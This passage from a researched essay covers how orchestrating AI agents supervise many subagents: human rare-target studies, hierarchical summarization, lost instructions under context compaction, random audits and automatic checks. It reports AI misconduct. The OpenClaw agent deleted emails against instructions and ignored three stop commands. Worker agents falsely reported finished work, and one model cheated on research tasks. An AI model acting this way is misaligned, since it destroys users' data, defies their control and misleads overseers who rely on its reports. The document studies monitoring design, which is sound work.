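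The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players had to spot 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A supervisor who regularly catches common faults, such as failed tests, may therefore still overlook a kind that appears in one in a thousand reports.

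How precisely searchers know what to look for also matters. In *How did I miss that?*, Wolfe and colleagues (2017) asked people to look for both specific objects and anything in certain categories, as a radiologist checking for one disease should also report signs of another. When the category targets were rarer than the specific ones, people missed 37.5% of the category targets and only 5% of the specific objects. The gap disappeared only when category targets were four times as common as specific ones. An orchestrator usually looks for anything that seems wrong, which is an even broader category.

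Researchers disagree about how far these laboratory results apply to professionals. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) cites evidence that trained radiologists and airport screeners also miss more when targets are rare. Fleck and Mitroff cited a large radiology study that found no significant effect. They also noted that radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on an image, while their own participants averaged less than three seconds.

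The effect has proved hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including slowing people down and having two people search together. The only one that increased detection was giving people bursts of searches with frequent targets and feedback on their answers. It also increased false alarms, as a lower threshold for reporting a target would. In the 2026 experiments, mixing in searches with known targets and giving feedback also reduced misses. The benefit depended on how often the known targets were of the same kind as the real ones, so it carried over poorly to other kinds.

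Developers could copy this method by planting known faults in an orchestrator's reports and telling it which ones it missed. The human results suggest that they would have to plant many kinds of fault and should watch for more false alarms.

### Accidents, departures and morale

Researchers studying ordinary workplaces have mostly measured how a group performs rather than what its supervisor notices. In *Empowerment, span of control, and safety performance in work teams*, Hechanova-Alampay and Beehr (2001) studied 24 workgroups with 531 employees at a large chemical company that had recently reorganized. They took spans of control and accident data from company records and asked employees about unsafe behaviour in an anonymous survey. Trained raters judged each group's empowerment, meaning how much authority it had over its own work.

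Among the 24 groups studied at this company, accidents and unsafe behaviour were more common in groups with wider spans (more people per supervisor) and less common in empowered groups. Span and empowerment together accounted for a third of the variation in safety, but when the researchers analysed both at once, only empowerment independently predicted it. Wide spans and low empowerment presumably went together in this company, and 24 groups are too few to separate their effects well. The result therefore gives weak support to the idea that a stretched supervisor overlooks hazards. Groups with the authority to stop unsafe work may need less watching.

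Among airline teams that prepare flights for departure, those with fewer people per supervisor performed better. This may be because these supervisors worked alongside their staff, coached them and gave them feedback, and the staff coordinated better with one another. At American Airlines, where each supervisor had many more people than at Southwest Airlines, supervisors had few chances to observe the work, and arm's-length performance measures tended to replace contact with workers. An orchestrator that reads only short reports is in much the same position as American's supervisors. But the benefit at the airlines came through coordination among the staff, so it is weak evidence about how many faults a supervisor with fewer people catches.

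Office managers are nonetheless supervising more people. Harter's *Span of Control* reports that the average American manager in Gallup's surveys had 12.1 direct reports in 2025, up from 10.9 the year before and almost 50% more than in 2013. A few very large teams raise this average. The median is five or six, and 13% of managers have 25 or more.

Gallup measures engagement (roughly, how committed people are to their work), productivity, wellbeing and staff turnover. In seven studies with 44,025 responses, about seven in ten employees who strongly agreed that they had received meaningful feedback in the past week were engaged, whatever the size of their team. Only one in four of the other employees were engaged. Engaged employees may also remember feedback more favourably, so the feedback may not have caused the whole difference. A manager could do well on all of Gallup's measures while approving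 faulty work. Gallup also sells tools for selecting and coaching managers, so it has a reason to favour the conclusion that a manager's talent matters more than team size.

### What lets a supervisor handle more

In Gallup's data, managers' engagement varies with how much work of their own they do, a condition with a clear parallel among agents. Nearly all managers do some, and it takes up a median of 40% of their time. Those who spend less than that tend to be more engaged than average regardless of team size, while those who spend more are less engaged, and the gap widens as the team grows. The arithmetic alone makes this plausible, since a manager who spends 16 hours of a 40-hour week on other work has 24 left, and half an hour with each of 25 people takes up more than half of that.

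Cursor's executor, which wrote code itself while supervising workers, failed in a similar way. Unlike a manager's own work, an orchestrator's also does lasting harm to its supervision, because every file it edits stays in its context alongside the reports it has to judge.

**Skilled subordinates** reduce the need for supervision. In *Do It Often, Do It Better* (2021), patients whose anesthesia came from an experienced pair of caregivers had 39% lower odds of complications or death. That is a larger difference than Burns and colleagues found between narrow and wide coverage, although the two studies counted different complications. *Association between surgeon experience, level of supervision, and outcomes after hip fracture* (2026) reports practically the same risk of death for 8,309 operations by supervised trainee surgeons and 3,056 by unsupervised ones, after adjustment for differences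 between the patients.

That doesn't show that supervision was useless. Hospitals presumably let trainees operate alone when the trainee was capable and the case was simple, and kept supervisors for other operations. An orchestrator could similarly read the transcripts of subagents with difficult assignments and rely on reports from the rest, provided it can tell in advance which assignments are difficult.

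**Routine work** permits wider spans, as in the telemetry unit, because when every subordinate produces the same kind of signal, the supervisor can compare it with a fixed standard and software can do part of the comparing. Gallup's results for teams of 20 or more fit this only loosely. Engaged large teams were more productive in services, transportation and healthcare, but results elsewhere varied widely. Gallup did not measure how routine the work was.

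**Separate checks** relieve the supervisor of having to catch everything alone. In anesthesia, someone who watches only one patient is always in the room and can call for help. In breast screening, a second reader checks the same images, and *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding test cases to the workload did not lead to more cancers being found than double reading did. But Wolfe and colleagues found no improvement when two people searched together. Two readers can probably help more if they judge separately, since a partner's quick "no" may discourage a longer look. For agents, that would mean giving a second reviewer the subagent's work without the orchestrator's verdict.

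## Hierarchical summarization: how it works, what it loses and how it has been tested

An orchestrator can have other agents read reports in groups and pass up one summary per group, instead of reading every report itself. If the combined summaries are still too long, more agents summarize them. Each reader then has less text to judge, but a summary at any level can omit an anomaly before it reaches the orchestrator.

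### 400 transcripts in groups of 20

Suppose that 400 subagents have each left a 60,000-token transcript, or 24 million tokens in all. A separate agent reads each transcript and writes a 1,000-token summary. An orchestrator that read all the summaries itself would face 400,000 tokens. An extra level works as follows:

1. The software divides the 400 summaries into 20 groups of 20.
2. A group reader takes each group (20,000 tokens) and condenses it into a 1,000-token group summary.
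3. The orchestrator reads the 20 group summaries (20,000 tokens).

Every reader above the first level now reads 20,000 tokens, and the total reading above that level rises only from 400,000 tokens to 420,000. One more level would cover 8,000 transcripts. But a group summary has room for an average of only 50 tokens per transcript, or fewer than 40 words.

Whether the extra level pays depends on three quantities. Let *f* be the share of anomalies that appear in the 400 first summaries, *q* the share of those that the group readers pass on, and *D*(*n*) the share that the orchestrator notices when it has *n* summaries to read. Without the extra level, it catches *f* × *D*(400) of all anomalies. With it, the orchestrator catches *f* × *q* × *D*(20). Since *f* is in both expressions, the extra level pays when

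*q* × *D*(20) > *D*(400).

In an invented example, an orchestrator notices 90% of anomalies when it reads 20 summaries and 50% when it reads 400. If group readers pass on 90% of the anomalies in the first summaries, the orchestrator catches 81% of them, which is more than the 50% it would catch by reading everything itself. If they pass on only 50%, it catches 45%, so the extra level makes supervision worse. The break-even point is 56%, and it rises as the orchestrator gets better at reading long contexts. If the orchestrator noticed 85% of anomalies among 400 summaries, the extra level would help only if the group readers passed on more than 94%.

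The comparison is fair only if both designs raise the same number of false alarms. In the signal-detection model with a *d′* of 3, a reader that accepts a 5% chance of any false alarm catches 58% of faults among 20 summaries and 26% among 400. But 20 such readers with 20 summaries each would raise an average of one false alarm between them, and a single reader allowed the same average across all 400 would also catch 58%. Dividing the reading therefore helps only to the extent that, for the given model and task, context rot makes faulty work harder to distinguish from sound work in longer inputs.

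### What summaries leave out

A summarizer has to judge importance from the text it is given. In the earlier example of 60 subagents that each needed three attempts to install a program, the extra attempts look trivial in any one transcript. A good summary would omit them, so no reader above the first level would see the pattern.

Information about missing results is also easily lost. A group reader that receives 19 of 20 summaries has no text about the missing one, so it will probably write an ordinary group summary unless it also has the list of assignments. The gap would stay visible if each summary had to state how many results its writer expected and how many arrived.

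Some anomalies appear only when several transcripts are considered together. Suppose a job has a total budget of $5,000, and each of its ten subagents may spend up to $1,000. If each makes one $900 purchase, they all stay within their own limits but spend $9,000 in total. The ten purchases fall into three groups, and the table compares ordinary summaries with summaries that must include a running total.

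| Summary | Ordinary wording | With a required total |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, four purchases | All purchases within the limit | $3,600 spent |
| Group B, three purchases | All purchases within the limit | $2,700 spent |
| Group C, three purchases | All purchases within the limit | $2,700 spent |
| Whole job | All purchases within the limit | $9,000 spent of $5,000 |

Every ordinary summary is accurate, yet the job has overspent by $4,000. No single group exceeds the budget, so a group reader that added up its group's purchases would find nothing wrong. The orchestrator can discover the problem only if it receives the amounts.

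A running total takes up a few tokens and stays exact through any number of levels, because adding the group totals gives the same result as adding the individual purchases. Counts, maximums and minimums also combine this way, as do averages if each group reports both a total and a count. The number of different files that subagents edited can't be added up this way, because the groups' files may overlap. If two groups each report ten files, the combined number could be anywhere from 10 to 20, so whoever combines the reports needs the lists of files.

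Required fields help only if somebody thinks of them in advance. If nobody asked for spending totals, a later pass over the 400 transcripts could still extract them, as long as the transcripts have been kept. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), a guide to running coding agents, recommends storing an unaltered record and treating every summary as a product that software can rebuild from it.

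### Tests on books and on computer use

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported the best-known early test of the method in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). They trained GPT-3, which could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, to summarize passages of novels, then to summarize groups of those summaries, and so on up to the whole book. Each step typically shortened the text by a factor of five to ten. They chose this method partly to make the model easier to supervise, since people could judge one step at a time without reading a novel of more than 100,000 words.

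For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated the summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and more than 15% scored 5, but the average was well below that of human summaries. Whole-book summaries also scored lower than any individual step, because they contained errors from every level below them.

Another test comes closer to measuring what a level of summarization loses. A separate model answered questions about books and films using only the summaries. It scored 21.0 with the summaries from the level just below the top and 18.5 with the final summary, on a measure of how closely its answers matched the correct ones. The last level had evidently removed some information the model needed. But the questions were about ordinary facts in the stories, so the difference does not show how many anomalies a level would lose.

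Some of the errors arose because the model saw only a small part of the book. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, and the model mistook this for a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues also expected the model to have difficulty with themes that build up from small details, such as growing resentment, when each detail is too minor to include in a chapter summary. The repeated installation attempts present the same problem.

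The people who rated single steps compared each summary only with the text the model was given for that step, not with the book, so a faithful summary of a mistaken summary could get full marks. An orchestrator that checks group summaries only against the summaries beneath them would miss the same errors. Keeping the summaries from every level makes it possible to trace a suspicious statement back to the original passage.

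In February 2025, Anthropic described a monitoring system that uses this method. Once Claude could operate a computer, the company needed to find misuse that might look harmless in any one exchange. A request to click a button, for example, could be part of testing a website or one of thousands of fraudulent clicks on advertisements. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes a system with two levels. A model first condenses each exchange, which may be hundreds of thousands of tokens long, to a few hundred tokens. In a second call, a model reads up to hundreds of these summaries, usually from one user, and reports on the overall pattern, with a harm rating and citations of typical exchanges.

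Anthropic's staff compared a sample of the first-level summaries with the originals. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether the use was harmful. The system also flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, although its instructions did not specifically mention such attempts. This is direct evidence that summaries can preserve an unanticipated problem when the summarizer has a general instruction to look for harm.

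The 98% is the share of summaries that were complete, which can differ from the share of anomalies that the summaries caught. If eight of 400 summaries (2%) were incomplete and only eight transcripts contained anomalies, the summaries could have missed every anomaly. Anomalies are probably harder to summarize than routine work, so completeness on a mixed sample may overstate how many of them the summaries include.

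When a human reviewer agreed that a pattern summary suggested misuse, they read the cited exchanges and a random sample of others. This is a good way to catch false alarms, but it cannot reveal misses because reviewers did not do this for users whose summaries looked innocent. Sumers and colleagues also measured how well the system's harm ratings matched human judgement but did not publish the figures.

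### Letting the reader return to the originals

A summary tree fixes what each reader sees before anyone knows which details will matter. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, December 2025) tested a more flexible method. The software stores the input outside the model's context, as a variable in a programming environment. At first the model sees little more than the input's length and opening. It then writes code to look at parts of the input, calls other models on slices of it and stores their answers in more variables. Only short extracts of what the code prints enter the main model's context.

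To check 400 transcripts for overspending, such a model could write a loop that asks a smaller model to list the purchases in each transcript, then adds up the amounts in code. If the total looked wrong, it could go back to the ten relevant transcripts. The original text stays available, and software can add or sort the intermediate results without rewording them because they are data.

The researchers tested the method on part of Oolong, the aggregation test in which models classify and count many short texts. They also wrote a harder version, OOLONG-Pairs, whose answers depend on nearly every pair of entries. The inputs were 131,000 tokens long for Oolong and 32,000 for OOLONG-Pairs. "One level" in the table means the main model could call other models, but those models could not call others.

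| Method | GPT-5, Oolong | GPT-5, pairs | Qwen3-Coder, Oolong | Qwen3-Coder, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model reads the input directly | 44.0 | 0.1 | 36.0 | 0.1 |
| Agent that compacts its context | 46.0 | 0.1 | 44.1 | 0.3 |
| Recursive, no calls to other models | 36.0 | 43.9 | 43.5 | 17.3 |
| Recursive, one level | 56.0 | 58.0 | 48.0 | 23.1 |
| Recursive, two levels | 56.5 | 65.5 | 26.0 | 19.0 |
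| Recursive, three levels | 58.0 | 76.0 | 32.0 | 21.1 |

Looking for pairs that meet a condition resembles looking for conflicts between reports, so the rise from 0.1 to 58 is encouraging for orchestrators. The results also illustrate the condition derived above, that an extra level helps only when the model running it is reliable enough. Extra levels helped GPT-5 with pairs but lowered Qwen3-Coder's Oolong score from 48 to 26 or 32. Qwen3-Coder often made errors in its code, and Zhang and colleagues found that giving the called models the same powers let those errors spread.

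The table is weaker evidence about compaction. Both inputs fit in GPT-5's window of 272,000 tokens, so the compacting agent probably had little need to compact. GPT-5 also scored 0.1 on pairs when it read the full text. All the scores measure whether a model answered a stated question correctly, not whether it would notice a conflict nobody asked about.

### Agreeing on what a report must contain

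Requiring a running total is one case of the more general practice of specifying in advance what a subagent receives and must return. Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested the effect of such specifications in September 2026. They compared subagents to skills, which are packages of instructions that an agent loads into its own context, on 64 long tasks from SkillsBench.

When people had written the packages in the ordinary way, seldom stating inputs and outputs, skills did at least as well as subagents for every model. The researchers then had other agents write new packages that gave a step-by-step procedure and stated the expected input and output. For example, a package for processing security scans had to return a list of records, each with eight fields, including the affected software, its version and the severity. With these packages, subagents did better than skills, and smaller models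 gained most.

The new packages differed from the old ones in content as well as format, and the agents had derived them from successful runs on the same tasks, so the improvement may not come from the specifications alone. But skills and subagents used identical packages, so the comparison between them is fair.

Subagents also held up better as the researchers filled the initial context with descriptions of irrelevant tools. In another experiment with a small model, arranging the packages in a hierarchy helped, but adding more levels did not help further. The best results came from choosing among packages in the main context and leaving only the final, well-specified work to subagents. The experiments measured task success, but for supervision they suggest that delegation works best when reports have a fixed form, which is also when missing items are easiest to spot.

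### What compaction loses

An agent that compacts its context repeatedly also summarizes summaries. Each compaction covers the previous summary and whatever has happened since, so the user's first instructions are summarized again every time.

In a widely reported case from February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked the open-source AI agent OpenClaw to review an email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to take no action until told to. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, this had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. On the real inbox, the agent began deleting emails in bulk. A screenshot that Willison reproduced shows Yue telling it to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 p.m. while it carried on. Yue then ran to the computer and shut it down there.

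Yue wrote that the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction: "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction." That explanation is plausible, but it rests on Yue's account, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) also attributes it to Yue. Yue had also tried to delete every instruction telling the agent to be proactive, but was not sure whether one remained. Compaction was probably not the only problem, because a lost instruction would not explain why the agent ignored three new ones.

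In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reproduced the central part of the incident. They gave an agent running on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b a similar inbox and the same kind of instruction, and compacted its context once it passed 100,000 tokens. A scripted message then told the agent to continue but did not give it permission to delete anything. Across 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but it deleted emails afterwards in 30 of them.

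The summary kept the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent violated it by deleting emails in 2 of those 25 (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%), so losing the instruction made a violation much more likely. When the researchers repeated the instruction just after compaction, violations fell from 30 sessions to 13, which means the agent sometimes broke the rule even with it in context.

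In a larger test, the researchers added instructions to long conversations, such as to ask for confirmation before an action, and checked whether the instructions survived compaction. On average, 17% did. Far fewer survived in longer contexts. In one set of conversations with tool use, retention reached about 90% at 10,000 tokens of context, but at 100,000 tokens gpt-oss-120b kept only 36% with the better of two prompts. The summaries stayed about the same length, so the longer contexts were also compressed much more heavily. This favours small groups in a summary tree, although they require more levels.

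More recent models do better. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined 44 real coding sessions with Claude Code and found that 81% of 269 user instructions survived the next compaction. The summaries lost 6% of statements about what to build, but 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of instructions about what to leave alone.

The same researchers ran frontier models on long tasks and varied how soon compaction began. In one task, the agent had to recreate a program under three rules: it could not copy the original, use the internet or wrap the original in new code. Although a prompt told the model to keep any constraints when it summarized, an average of 0.9 of the three rules were missing from the first summary, 1.9 from the tenth and 2.7 from the thirtieth. By model, the average number of missing rules was 0.5 for Claude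 Opus 4.6, 1.8 for GPT-5.4 and 2.7 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

These losses do not compound as simply as in Williamson's model of control loss, in which every level keeps the same share. About one rule was left after ten compactions, whereas less than a tenth of one rule would have been left if each compaction had lost 31% of the remaining rules, as the first one did. A rule that survives the first summary may be more prominent in the next one, and the models that keep rules well pull up the average. Applying the first level's loss rate to every level of a summary tree may therefore overstate what later levels lose.

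Task scores showed almost none of this. For Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, they were nearly the same whether compaction began at 160,000 or 380,000 tokens. Salle and colleagues explain that an agent can recover its progress by rereading its files, but the rules existed only in its context. However, on one set of tasks, replicating research papers, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 with early compaction and about 0.60 with later compaction. The cheating that the researchers saw began before the first compaction, so lost rules did not cause it.

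An orchestrator that loses an instruction may also fail to notice when a subagent violates it. If the user said not to change the payment code and compaction drops that rule, a subagent may openly report that it changed it, and the orchestrator will have no reason to object. None of these studies tested whether orchestrators miss violations in this way.

Keeping rules outside the summary helps far more than instructing the summarizer to keep them. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message, copy any lasting instruction into a separate list and attach the list after every compaction. The list contained 90% to 95% of the instructions. When a model had to choose between an action that followed an instruction and one that broke it, it chose correctly 93% to 96% of the time with the list and about 54% without it, which is close to chance. Like the running total, the list works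 because nobody has to decide again at each level whether to keep an item.

### Reading a random sample

An auditor can look for what the summaries omit by reading a random sample of the full transcripts. A sample of 20 out of 400 is 1.2 million tokens, or 5% of the total. The auditor should be a fresh agent, because Garg's orchestrator filled its own context by fetching just two transcripts.

If one transcript is faulty, the chance that the sample includes it is 20/400, or 5%. If 20 are faulty, the chance of including at least one is about

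1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

(The exact figure is 65%, because the auditor never reads the same transcript twice.) These chances assume that the auditor recognizes every fault it reads. If it recognizes 80% of them, the chances fall to 4% and about 56%.

Random audits therefore tend to catch common problems but miss isolated ones. If 20 of the 400 transcripts are faulty, the auditor has to read 55 to have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only one is faulty, it has to read 380. Finding no faults in a sample is also less reassuring than it seems. Even if 54 of the 400 transcripts were faulty, a random sample of 20 would contain none of them about 5% of the time.

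The selection has to be random for these figures to hold. Reading the transcripts with the most worrying summaries will probably find more faults per token, but it will not find the faults that the summaries leave out. Anthropic's reviewers read both cited and random exchanges, although only for users already under suspicion. Taking some of the random sample from work that looked sound would extend that practice to missed faults.

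### Checking claims against the work itself

Another option is to test a subagent's claims without relying on its account. Jarmak cites a result that shows why this is needed, from 1,750 runs by four models on 50 tasks. One model submitted a finished solution every time, but an outside check accepted only 44% of its solutions. A submission from that model therefore gave no information about whether the work was correct.

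*Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (Wang, Paulsen and colleagues, 2026) describes Reboot, a system that translates programs into Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors. The researchers built Reboot on the assumption that worker agents' claims may be false. After each attempt, a worker reports its status, and separate mechanisms determine what happens next.

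| Worker's claim | How it may be wrong | What Reboot does |
|---|---|---|
| The work is done | Tests fail, or some tests are missing | Compiles the program, runs the tests, reviews the code and returns any faults |
| More work is needed | The worker is retrying without progress | Compares the attempt with earlier ones and suggests a next step |
| The worker is stuck | It could continue | Suggests a next step, and may ask a person if this keeps happening |
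| The task is impossible | Another approach exists | Asks a person |

In one run, a worker added support for text-search patterns over several attempts, and the number of passing tests rose from 122 to all 168. The worker then reported that it was done, but a review found 11 compiler warnings, so the system sent the work back. In another run, the check found that a test was missing from the set the worker had run, which no one could have learned from the worker's report alone.

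Reboot translated six programs of 6,000 to 23,000 lines. Each translation took 28 to 90 hours and needed a person to step in between 1 and 11 times. Every translation passed all the tests that the system had, but only 62% to 92% of the tests that the researchers had written and kept hidden. An orchestrator that treats a full set of passed tests as proof of correct work would miss the errors that the hidden tests exposed, however carefully it read the report.

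Automatic checks have a large advantage as teams grow. Testing the work of 400 subagents takes more computing than testing the work of 20, but it adds almost nothing to the orchestrator's context if the orchestrator sees only the failures.

Checks cover every subagent but test only the properties somebody chose, while random audits can find any fault the reader recognizes but cover few subagents. In an invented example with 100 anomalies, the first summaries contain 80, and the extra level and the orchestrator together catch 81% of those, or about 65. If checks caught half of the remaining 35, the total would rise to about 82. Auditing 5% of the transcripts would then add only about one more.

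An audit is more useful for measuring the summaries. When the auditor finds a fault in a transcript, it can check whether the first summary mentioned that fault and whether the group summary did. Over many jobs, those counts would give *f* and *q*, the two shares used in the arithmetic of hierarchical summarization, neither of which is available from these tests.
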